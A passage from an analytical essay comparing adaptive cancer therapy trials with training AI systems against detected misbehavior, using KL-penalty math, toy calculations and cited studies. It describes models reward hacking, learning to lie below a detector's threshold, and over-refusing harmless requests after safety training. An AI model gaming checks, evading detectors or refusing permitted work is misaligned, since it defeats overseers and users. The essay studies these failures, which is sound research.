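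There is a reasonable case for this definition of progression. Soboleva and colleagues point out that the usual imaging criteria direct doctors to stop a treatment once a tumor has grown more than 20% beyond its smallest size, and adaptive therapy deliberately allows more regrowth than that. But the gap between 33.5 and 14.3 months then depends partly on the definition, while the survival comparison does not.

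### The dispute over the comparison group

The 2017 paper claimed a significant improvement over the Moffitt comparison group and the phase 3 trial. Mistry (2021) objected to both comparisons in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*.

The paper had not reported prognostic factors for the Moffitt comparison group, such as hemoglobin and the blood enzymes lactate dehydrogenase and alkaline phosphatase. These help predict how long a patient on abiraterone will do well, so one group might have been healthier than the other. The phase 3 trial was also a poor comparison because its patients had enrolled before their first dose, while the Moffitt patients had to show a good response first. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until someone ran a proper randomized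 trial.

Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Response to Mistry*, called these questions legitimate and the two comparison groups "imperfect controls". They published details of each patient. The average Gleason score, which grades how abnormal a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, was 7.85 in the continuous group and 7.94 in the adaptive group. Average PSA before abiraterone was 36.5 and 29.7 respectively, and the cancer had spread to similar places in both groups. Every patient had hemoglobin above 10. Doctors had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, so nobody can check whether the groups had similar levels, and the reply gives no figures for alkaline phosphatase.

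The groups did not differ significantly in Gleason score or PSA, but with 33 men, a test can easily miss a difference large enough to matter.

Invented numbers can illustrate Mistry's point about selecting patients who respond early. Suppose that abiraterone works well in two-thirds of men, who progress after 20 months on average, and poorly in the rest, who progress after 5. The average time to progression would be 15 months in a trial that enrolled everyone, but 20 months in a trial that gave the same treatment and enrolled only men who had already responded well. The phase 3 comparison has this bias. The comparison with other Moffitt patients largely avoids it, because those men also had to show a 50% fall in PSA. Within two months, 15 of the 17 adaptive patients and 12 of the 16 others had done so.

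A harder problem is that the patients chose their own treatment. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) notes that patients may be uneasy about pausing treatment and not knowing when it will resume. A man who feels well may be more willing to pause a drug that is working than a man whose cancer has been growing quickly, so the pauses could look effective even if they did nothing.

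Suppose half the patients have slow disease and progress after 36 months on average, while the other half have fast disease and progress after 12, whichever treatment they get. If three-quarters of the slow cases choose adaptive therapy and three-quarters of the fast cases refuse it, the adaptive group will average 30 months and the continuous group 18. To get averages of 33.5 and 14.3 months, about 90% of the slow cases would have to choose adaptive therapy and about 90% of the fast cases refuse it. That seems like a lot of self-selection, though less would be enough if patients differed more than in this example.

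Zhang and colleagues also describe the comparison group differently across their papers. In the 2017 paper, it includes men who began treatment before the trial opened and men who declined to join. In the later papers, all the men in the group chose standard treatment. Men treated earlier may have had fewer options after abiraterone failed, which would affect their survival.

Patient selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but nobody knows how much it does explain. The Moffitt group had planned a randomized trial to find out. According to their reply, they dropped it because doctors had begun prescribing abiraterone earlier in the disease.

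### What PSA records can reveal about competition

In the 2022 paper, Zhang and colleagues also used the patients' PSA records to estimate how strongly the cells compete, merging the T+ and TP cells into a single sensitive type. They estimated that sensitive cells grow by 1.56% per day and resistant cells by 0.91%, and that one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells about six times as much as another resistant cell does. Before the trial they had assumed a ratio of about two.

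With *S*, *R* and *K* as in the two-equation example, resistant cells in the new model grow at a rate proportional to

1 − (*R* + 6*S*)/*K*

In the model, resistant cells decline while the drug is paused, instead of merely growing more slowly, whenever sensitive cells fill more than a sixth of the carrying capacity. In the simulations, resistant cells nearly disappear after three or four well-timed cycles, and the patient could in theory continue cycling forever. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened in the four men who were still cycling after more than four years.

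The trial's investigators attribute most of the failures to overtreatment. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, but patients were scanned only every three months, so some men stayed on abiraterone for weeks or months after their PSA had fallen by half. In some cases it fell below 10% of its starting value. In the simulations, treating for this long kills so many sensitive cells that the resistant ones take over. Restarting the drug late did little harm. Stopping after a PSA fall of only 20% also worked better in the simulations, but the doctors had chosen 50% as a compromise because a smaller fall would have required more tests and visits.

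These estimates are much less secure than the survival figures. At best, PSA tracks the total number of cancer cells, so the division into sensitive and resistant cells comes from the model, which also assumes that both kinds produce the same amount of PSA. But PSA production depends on a cell's response to testosterone, which the resistant cells no longer need. If they make little PSA, they could multiply for some time without anyone noticing.

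Zhang and colleagues also report that men with a larger share of resistant cells before treatment progressed sooner. They estimated that share by fitting their model to each man's PSA record, which for many patients included the relapse. A man who relapsed early would tend to get a high estimate, so the correlation is not independent support for the model. If the explanation of the failures is right, men who stop treatment promptly at the threshold should do better than men who stop late. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients to stop promptly or late.

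### Older trials of intermittent hormone therapy

Doctors had been pausing hormone treatment for prostate cancer long before the Moffitt trial, partly to spare patients side effects such as fatigue, hot flashes and bone loss. The largest randomized trial, SWOG 9346, enrolled men whose metastatic cancer still responded to testosterone suppression. *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease* reports that among 1,535 men with a median follow-up of 9.8 years, median survival was 5.8 years on continuous treatment and 5.1 years on intermittent.

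The difference was not statistically significant, but it was unfavorable to adaptive therapy. *Survivorship Challenges in Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the Era of Prolonged Survival* (2026) notes that the trial failed to show, as intended, that intermittent treatment was not worse by more than an acceptable margin.

The Moffitt researchers say SWOG 9346 was not a fair test of adaptive therapy. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) describes SWOG 9346's treatment rule. Every man first had seven months of combined hormone treatment, and only those whose PSA fell below 4 could enter the randomized part. The men on intermittent treatment then paused until their PSA rose above 20, or back to its starting value if that had been lower. They then resumed treatment until their PSA was below 4 again. Doctors could restart treatment earlier if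 a patient had symptoms.

In the group's simulations, the first seven months of treatment kill nearly all the sensitive cells. Almost none are left to compete with the resistant cells when a man first pauses treatment, so intermittent treatment does no better than continuous treatment. The group makes a similar criticism of another trial, whose fixed eight-month intervals it considers too long.

This may be right, but the simulations came after the results. SWOG 9346 shows that pausing treatment and using less of a drug isn't enough to improve survival. If adaptive therapy works, its benefit must depend on when doctors stop and restart treatment.

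### A trial at an earlier stage of the disease

Zhang and colleagues tested their own rule in a phase 1b trial of men at the same stage as those in SWOG 9346. They limited the first round of combined treatment to about three months so that more of the treatment-sensitive cells would survive. Men whose PSA had fallen by more than 75% then stopped all hormone treatment. They restarted when PSA or scans showed progression, and stopped again once PSA had halved.

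Testosterone recovers during such a pause, so the doctors also used its level to decide which drugs to restart. If it was above 100 nanograms per deciliter, they restarted only the drug that stops the testes from making testosterone. If it was between 50 and 100, they restarted only a newer drug such as abiraterone. If it was below 50, they restarted both.

At a median follow-up of 26 months, 2 of 16 men had progressed on scans while on treatment, both at 28 months. Eight had spent less than 40% of the time on hormone treatment. The trial had no comparison group, and its main purpose was to find out whether the approach was feasible. The researchers declared success because none of the 16 had progressed on scans within a year. But they counted a man as evaluable only after he had followed the protocol for at least 12 months, which makes it difficult for an early failure to appear in the results.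 (The paper also gives the median time to progression in the first Moffitt trial as 30.4 months instead of 33.5, for the same cutoff date.)

The PSA results do not fit well with the group's explanation of SWOG 9346. In the other 2022 paper, they take the fall of PSA into the normal range as confirmation that treatment had nearly eliminated the sensitive cells. In the phase 1b trial, PSA fell by more than 90% in every patient, and the median low was 0.09, far below the 4 that SWOG 9346 required. By the same reasoning, these men should have had hardly any sensitive cells left either. Yet the two who seemed to benefit most had no cancer visible on scans after the first round of treatment. Newer drugs may suppress PSA without killing as many cells, which would explain the low readings. Alternatively, some men may be able to pause treatment safely for so long mainly because it has removed nearly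 all of their cancer, rather than because of competition between cells.

Another recent trial, A-DREAM, deliberately chose men who had responded deeply to prolonged treatment, and had them stop their drugs. *Survivorship Challenges in Metastatic Prostate Cancer in the Era of Prolonged Survival* describes preliminary results presented in 2026, in which 41% of the men were still off treatment with normal testosterone 18 months later. Doctors may have good reason to offer these pauses, but the pauses do not involve keeping a large population of treatment-sensitive cells alive.

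### Evidence from mice and tumor DNA

In mice, researchers can assign treatments at random and examine the resistant cells directly. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025), Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues gave mice with ovarian tumors either standard doses of carboplatin or doses adjusted to the tumor's response. The mice on adaptive treatment survived significantly longer than those on standard treatment, and their average daily dose was no higher.

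The timing of the doses is the more likely reason that patients on adaptive therapy lived longer, since a higher daily dose does not explain the difference. This fits with SWOG 9346, where patients on intermittent treatment took less of the drug than those on continuous treatment and lived no longer.

Hockings and colleagues also found that carboplatin-resistant cells did worse than sensitive cells without the drug, in the laboratory and in mice. The resistant cells divided less and died more often, while the sensitive cells grew back. This is better evidence that resistance is a disadvantage without the drug than anything in the prostate trials, which never measured resistant cells separately.

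Gatenby's original mouse experiments used another ovarian cancer, and breast cancer experiments offer some support too. *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model* (2024) reports that adaptive therapy was effective in mice with a human breast cancer that resisted hormone treatment, and suggests that switching between two drugs might improve the therapy. In an earlier breast cancer experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, tumors stayed under control longest when researchers kept adjusting the dose to hold tumor size steady.

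Researchers can now track resistant cells in patients by testing the blood for fragments of tumor DNA. Wu and colleagues describe a colorectal cancer trial, CHRONOS, in which these tests helped identify patients whose resistant cells had cleared during a break from treatment. Some of them then responded to the same type of drug again. Another colorectal trial, IMPROVE, found that breaks during the first course of treatment can extend survival and reduce side effects, particularly when the tumor is on the left side of the bowel.

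Wu and colleagues argue that doctors should use these tests to check whether adaptive therapy is working as intended in each patient. If resistant cells keep spreading during the pauses, the treatment may need to change. Doctors could not detect this spread from total tumor size until later.

But a pause in treatment can work for more than one reason. Resistant cells may decline because sensitive cells crowd them out, or because resistance itself makes them do badly without the drug, whether or not sensitive cells are present. In the second case a pause still helps, but the sensitive cells contribute little. The argument about AI training depends on detected misbehavior holding back hidden misbehavior, so only the first case would be a useful precedent. We can't distinguish the two from the clinical trials so far.

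### The randomized trials now under way

Two trials should better show whether adaptive therapy helps patients. One, ANZadapt, compares it with continuous treatment in castrate-resistant prostate cancer, using either abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. According to Cancer SA, it uses the same PSA rule as the Moffitt trial. Clinical Trials Finder's *ANZadapt* lists a start date of November 2022 and 168 participants. ANZUP, the trials group that runs it in Australia and New Zealand, lists it on its *ANZadapt* page as in follow-up, with a target of 84 patients in those two countries.

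ACTOv tests adaptive carboplatin in women whose ovarian cancer has returned after responding to a platinum drug. Clinical Trials Finder's *Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian Cancer* lists a planned enrollment of 80. The comparison group gets carboplatin every three weeks, while the adaptive group gets a dose that depends on CA125, a blood marker used in roughly the same way as PSA. Doctors vary the size of each dose, as Gatenby first proposed, instead of switching between a full dose and none. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* lists November 30, 2026 as the end of recruitment.

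Neither trial appears to have reported results by early October 2026. Both are phase 2 trials, large enough to detect only a big effect. If 130 of the 168 patients in ANZadapt progress, the standard formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a 39% reduction in the rate of progression. The Moffitt medians imply a reduction of about 57% if progression happens at a steady rate, so ANZadapt would probably detect an effect of that size. If 65 of the 80 women in ACTOv progress, adaptive therapy would have to halve the rate of progression for the trial to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

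Random assignment will remove the bias from patients' choices, but the trials will still need a definition of progression that applies equally to both groups. Moffitt is also running smaller studies in melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. For breast cancer, the recent review *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* could cite only mathematical models and preclinical studies as evidence that adaptive therapy controls the disease for longer.

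## What counts as dose in training

In the first Moffitt trial, less treatment could only mean more time off abiraterone. Training against misbehavior has no single measure of dose. A developer who wants to train less hard can lower the penalty, stop sooner, hold the model closer to its starting point, change the detector, or change where the training examples come from. Some of these changes work against each other.

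### The training objective

In the program-repair example, the reward was *T* − *λF*: 1 if the tests pass, minus a penalty *λ* if the detector flags the attempt. Developers often add a third term:

objective = average of (*T* − *λF*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage began. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. It is the average, over responses the trained model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. If the reference model gives a certain response one time in 100 and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The usual reason for this KL penalty, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement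 Learning* (2026), is that a model trained only to maximize a learned reward may exploit errors in that reward.

The penalty *λ* sets the difference in reward between flagged and unflagged attempts. The weight *β* determines how strongly training penalizes any change to the model, good or bad.

The detector's recall, meaning the share of actual misbehavior it flags, determines how often *F* is 1. If it flags a share *q* of hacks that pass the tests, these hacks earn 1 − *qλ* on average. A penalty of 1 with 90% recall and a penalty of 1.8 with 50% recall both subtract 0.9 on average. But the second detector misses half of all hacks, and a model that learns which half can avoid the penalty. Higher recall usually means more false alarms. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) had to let their detector flag up to 25% of truthful responses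 to raise its recall from 35% to 99.8%.

The number of training steps affects how close the model gets to the objective's maximum, though it is not part of the objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, also matters. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of one millionth, while a method that rewards varied output instead often needed a rate at least ten times smaller.

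Finally, the model can learn on-policy, from attempts it has just written, or off-policy, from a fixed dataset. During on-policy training, if the model happens to write a hack that the detector misses, the reward makes that hack more common, and the model then tries more variations of it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common off-policy method, uses fixed pairs of better and worse responses, so the model gets no feedback on anything it invents. Cundy and Gleave generally found much more undetected lying after on-policy training.

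### Why "moderate" is ambiguous

If training reaches the maximum of the objective, the trained model's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/*β*), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as a baseline. Under this formula, the odds of a flagged hack relative to an honest repair fall by a factor of exp(*λ*/*β*). The odds of an honest repair relative to a failed attempt, which earns 0, rise by a factor of exp(1/*β*).

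| Penalty *λ* | KL weight *β* | Flagged hack relative to honest repair | Honest repair relative to failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22,000 times less likely | 22,000 times more likely |
| 10 | 1 | 22,000 times less likely | 2.7 times more likely |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 times less likely | 1.1 times more likely |

The last row is harsh by its penalty, which is ten times that of the first row, but mild by its effect, since it hardly changes the model's behavior. The first two rows suppress flagged hacks equally, but the first changes much more about the model. Among other things, it makes unflagged hacks 22,000 times more likely relative to failed attempts, because unflagged hacks earn the same reward as honest repairs. Advice to train moderately could therefore mean a smaller *λ* or a larger *β*, and each change would weaken the effect on flagged behavior further if a developer made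 both.

Some algorithms also rescale the reward, which changes what *λ* does. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used on-policy method, compares several attempts at the same task. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains three honest repairs, four failures and one flagged hack. With *λ* = 1, an honest repair scores 2.1 standard deviations above a failure. With *λ* = 10, the hack's very low reward increases the standard deviation, and the gap shrinks to 0.3. The heavier penalty pushes harder against the hack, but the model learns much less from that group about how to do the task. If a group contains only honest repairs and flagged hacks, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the rescaled scores.

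The learning rate can determine the outcome even when the training objective is fixed. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. When that wrong answer was the same for every problem, it began as about 13% of the accepted responses. Its share ended near 13% on average at one learning rate but rose by 60 percentage points at three times that rate, although the checker's reward was almost equally high in both cases.

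### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a developer optimizes a model harder and harder against an imperfect score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This reward model compared 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the comparisons, and then optimized language models against the proxies.

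The proxy score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. (Gao and colleagues call them *α* and *β*, but their *β* is not the KL weight.) The curve peaks where its slope, *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, is zero, at

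*d*\* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1)

Training improves quality until the model reaches the best distance, then makes it worse. At 2.7 times that distance, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the best distance, the model is no better than when it started.

Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one. The gain from this method is *d*(*a* − *bd*), which peaks at *a*/2*b* and falls to zero at twice that distance. They chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, and it probably fails for very small *d*, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

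Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses becoming unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy trained on responses where longer was better may keep rewarding length when answers are already far too long. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, with both following a bell curve, high scores would partly reflect luck. If quality and noise varied equally, half of any increase in the score would be real. Quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall.

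Quality peaks at an intermediate distance because the proxy becomes less reliable as the model moves away from its starting point. This doesn't require competition between behaviors, so the curves support stopping early but not the second premise, that detected misbehavior suppresses hidden misbehavior. They also don't show that the penalty should be small, because the best distance limits only how far the model moves overall, and a developer could stay within that limit while using a very large *λ*.

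Even within these limits, a developer would have trouble finding the peak. Gao and colleagues could see it because they had the gold score. In practice, the developer is like a doctor looking for the best constant dose in Viossat and Noble's simulations, where that dose exists but differs from patient to patient. A developer also can't take the best KL divergence from one method and apply it to another, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-*n* sampling to reach the same quality. And in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, a divergence that accompanied severe overoptimization in one model caused no immediate collapse in either a smaller or a larger model.

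Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty. It made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked like stopping early. They caution that this result could depend on their other settings. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do.

### What later work changed

Off-policy training has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the evidence that the score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

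Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best distance depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. In their model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(*K*, log *M*)

where *K* is the allowed KL divergence and *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Once *K* passes about log *M*, moving further gains nothing and risks overoptimization. Data therefore increases the safe distance very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, roughly doubles log *M* and raises the possible gain by about 40%, if every comparison is relevant to every prompt. In the main experiment, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, which is hardly different, while growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57%. These tests reweighted or selected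 responses from a fixed model and did not train a new one.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the √KL rule with an exact one for a model that reaches the maximum. In such a model, reward equals *β* times the logarithm of the probability ratio, plus a constant. Averaging this under the trained model and under the reference model, then subtracting, gives

gain in reward = *β* × [KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>) + KL(*π*<sub>ref</sub> ‖ *π*)]

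This is the gain in whatever reward the model was trained on. The paper's analysis of imperfect rewards assumes that their errors average out and leaves systematic bias for future work. A detector that always misses the same kind of hack has such a bias.

A KL penalty also bounds only the size of the change to the model, not its direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out. If the reference model hacks in 1% of its responses, a divergence of 1 nat is enough to raise that to about 36%. Hacking every time takes 4.6 nats, about the same divergence as picking the best of 270 samples produces. A small divergence keeps hacking rare only if the reference model hardly ever hacks.

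Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples in training with rule-based rewards, and say the penalty slows learning and may not improve the result. They propose instead penalizing the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the model's parameters change. They argue that hacks often sit on narrow peaks of the reward, where a small change in the response makes a large difference to the score. Their method did better than a KL penalty across their experiments, and in one it stopped a model from fooling the AI judge that graded its mathematics. But their theory does not rule out errors that cover a broad, flat region of the reward. A hack that a detector misses regardless of wording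 could be such an error.

A developer can also correct the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, adds *b* × *d* × ln *k* to the final gain. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round, which they did not test. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), similarly reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization but the benefit shrinks with each round.

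### What corresponds to toxicity

Doctors in an early trial find the maximum tolerated dose by raising the dose until too many patients have unacceptable side effects, then settling on a lower one. To apply this idea to AI training, we need to know what harm would be a reason for a developer to stop.

Lost capability is an obvious candidate for a measure of dose. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a model trained for step-by-step reasoning and trained it further to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples. One dataset paired each request with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained longer reasoning.

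| | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on immediate refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain instead | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on immediate refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy less and eliminated fewer harmful answers. Both datasets had the same number of examples and the model went through each five times, so the difference came from what the examples contained, which is more like a different drug than a lower dose. On another reasoning model, SafeChain lowered accuracy on one test from 49% to 41% without reducing harmful answers.

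The amount of capability a model loses in safety training depends so much on the method that there may be no fixed maximum dose. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attempts to reduce this loss, including one that keeps the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training.

Limiting how far training changes a model can also leave it less capable, whereas most drug toxicity comes from giving more of the drug. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. Training without a KL penalty made the wrong answers much rarer and brought true accuracy to 97.8%. With a KL penalty of *β* = 0.3, the wrong answers stayed as common as before and accuracy reached only 82.1%, because the penalty kept the model close to a reference model that was often wrong.

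Another candidate is excessive refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that a reasoning model refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in a standard test before safety training. After safety training, it refused 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with another. Both trained versions refused every harmful request stated directly in a long document, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from fragments. The side effect was severe even though training had not fully removed the original problem. In training against reward hacking, the equivalent would be a model that won't edit a test even when the test is wrong.

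A developer can measure both of these harms with ordinary tests, and users will probably complain about them. Losing the ability to detect misbehavior is different, because the developer sees fewer flags whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid the detector. One of Cundy and Gleave's models, trained with a detector that had 57% recall, ended up lying in 93% of its responses, and almost all of them scored below the detector's alarm threshold. Cundy and Gleave knew this because they had GPT-4o check the responses separately. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful responses, so a stricter threshold would have caught some of them but raised more false alarms. But the training detector's flag count would not have given anyone a reason to change the threshold.

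Rewards can be just as uninformative. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a faulty checker, each removing the same number of errors. The final reward from the checker was at least 0.973 out of 1 with either repair, but at one learning rate the models' true accuracy differed between the repairs by an average of 38 percentage points.

A developer who, like a doctor, raised the pressure until side effects such as lost capability or excessive refusal appeared could therefore go well past the point where the detector stopped working. The closest parallel in cancer is a tumor whose resistant cells make too little PSA for the doctor to notice their growth.

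## Whether detected and hidden misbehavior compete inside a model

The second premise is that detected misbehavior holds back hidden misbehavior, as drug-sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. A model's behaviors compete for probability rather than for space or nutrients.

### What the behaviors compete for

A model given a task has some probability of making each possible attempt at it. These probabilities correspond to the population of cells in a tumor. Each attempt is honest behavior, detected misbehavior or hidden misbehavior. The total probabilities of these three types add up to 1, so if one falls, at least one of the others has to rise.

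The formula for the end point of training with a KL penalty shows how this competition works. In the form derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), every behavior satisfies

ln *p* = ln *p*₀ + reward/*β* + *c*

where *p*₀ and *p* are the behavior's probabilities in the reference model and after training. The constant *c* is the same for every behavior and takes whatever value makes the total 1. It is the only way in which one behavior's reward can affect another behavior's probability. Penalizing detected hacks makes them rarer, which raises *c*, and a higher *c* multiplies the probability of everything else by the same factor.

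So there is competition, but removing detected hacks helps honest behavior exactly as much, in proportion, as it helps hidden hacks.

### A toy calculation

In this invented example, 90% of a model's attempts are honest at the start of training, 9% are hacks that the detector would flag, and 1% are hacks that it would miss. Honest attempts earn an average reward of 1. Hacks earn 2, because they also succeed on tasks that the model can't do honestly. The developer then subtracts 3 from the reward of every flagged hack, leaving it with −1. The table shows the shares at the end point of training, which are the starting shares multiplied by exp(reward/*β*) and rescaled to add up to 100%.

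| | Honest | Detected | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| *β* = 0.2, no penalty | 5.7% | 84.9% | 9.4% |
| *β* = 0.2, with penalty | 37.7% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| *β* = 1, no penalty | 76.8% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| *β* = 1, with penalty | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

At *β* = 0.2, the penalty makes hidden hacks and honest attempts each more than six times as common. The rise in hidden hacks looks a lot like competitive release, but total misbehavior, detected and hidden, falls from 94% to 62%. At *β* = 1, hidden hacks become only slightly more common, and total misbehavior falls from 23% to 4%.

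The ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts is (0.01/0.90) × exp(1/*β*), with or without the penalty. That is 1.65 at *β* = 0.2 and 0.03 at *β* = 1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the ratio between any two behaviors at the end point depends only on their starting probabilities, the difference between their rewards, and *β*. So two behaviors end up equally common when *β* equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in the logarithms of their starting probabilities. In the toy case this is 1/ln 90, or about 0.22, and hidden hacks outnumber honest attempts only when *β* is below that value. In the paper's small example with two well-rewarded behaviors, the formula predicted that the more common behavior would switch at a *β* of about 0.13, and the switch occurred between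 0.15 and 0.10.

In this example, increasing *β* from 0.2 to 1 reduces hidden hacks far more than any change to the penalty could, but it would also limit how much the model learns about the task.

If hidden hacks earned no more than honest work, the penalty would hardly affect how common they are. Their ratio to honest attempts would stay at 1 to 90 for every *β*, and removing all the detected hacks would raise their share from 1% to only 1.1%. Hidden hacks spread at the expense of honest work only if they earn a higher reward, which makes them most dangerous on tasks too hard to do honestly.

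### Where the freed probability goes

In the two-equation tumor model, killing sensitive cells leaves room that only resistant cells can fill. When training removes detected misbehavior from an AI system, either hidden misbehavior or honest behavior can fill the room, and this is the main difference between the two cases.

In the toy calculation, hidden hacks always make up 62% of whatever isn't detected when *β* = 0.2. Each percentage point of detected misbehavior that the penalty removes therefore becomes 0.62 points of hidden misbehavior and 0.38 points of honest behavior. Removing it is worthwhile unless a hidden hack does more than about 1.6 times (1/0.62) as much harm as a detected one. When *β* = 1, only 0.03 points become hidden misbehavior, so a hidden hack would have to be 34 times as harmful to outweigh the benefit.

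A factor of 1.6 isn't much, since a developer can block or correct flagged misbehavior after training, while misbehavior the detector misses may go on for months. Leaving some detected misbehavior alone would therefore be reasonable under some conditions, but the model would still misbehave often. Holding hidden hacks at 20% with *β* = 0.2 requires a penalty of only about 0.2, and leaves the model making detected hacks 68% of the time and honest attempts 12% of the time. Few developers would want to release such a model. A doctor who contains a tumor also leaves harmful cells alive, but killing those cells would not have replaced them with healthy ones.

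The comparison with cancer fits better as *β* gets smaller. When *β* is close to zero, honest behavior disappears because it earns less reward, and the penalty raises hidden hacks from 10% of attempts to 100%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe *β* = 0.001 as a common setting, which is close enough to zero to have this effect in the toy case. But these are the shares at the end point, and with a *β* this small, developers usually stop training long before the model gets there. A real network may also be unable to represent the end point exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, with a small *β*, such a network tends to collapse onto a few rewarded responses instead of keeping the variety that the formula implies.

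Experiments confirm that penalties can make good behavior more common without rewarding it directly. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems by lowering the probability of the steps that led to each wrong answer. Right answers had no effect on the training. One model, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of test problems on the first try, compared with 93.9% after ordinary GRPO training on both right and wrong answers.

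Zhu and colleagues explain this by examining a single update. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Penalizing a sampled word lowers its logit and raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. In the toy case, honest attempts start out 90 times as likely as hidden hacks, so a penalty by itself would heavily favor honest attempts. Hidden hacks overtake them only because the task reward favors the hacks.

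But their checker reliably identified wrong answers, so nothing corresponded to hidden misbehavior. The same method keeps a model's output more varied. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) similarly found that training on wrong answers alone preserved variety, while training on right answers alone quickly reduced it. Variety is usually desirable, but it may also preserve rare hacks long enough for the model to try them.

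### The path of training

Training rarely runs until nothing changes any more, so the path matters as well as the end point. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the simplest version of policy gradient training. Each behavior has one logit, training follows the average reward uphill, and there is no KL penalty. If *m* is the model's current average reward, the logarithm of the ratio of hidden hacks to honest attempts changes at the rate

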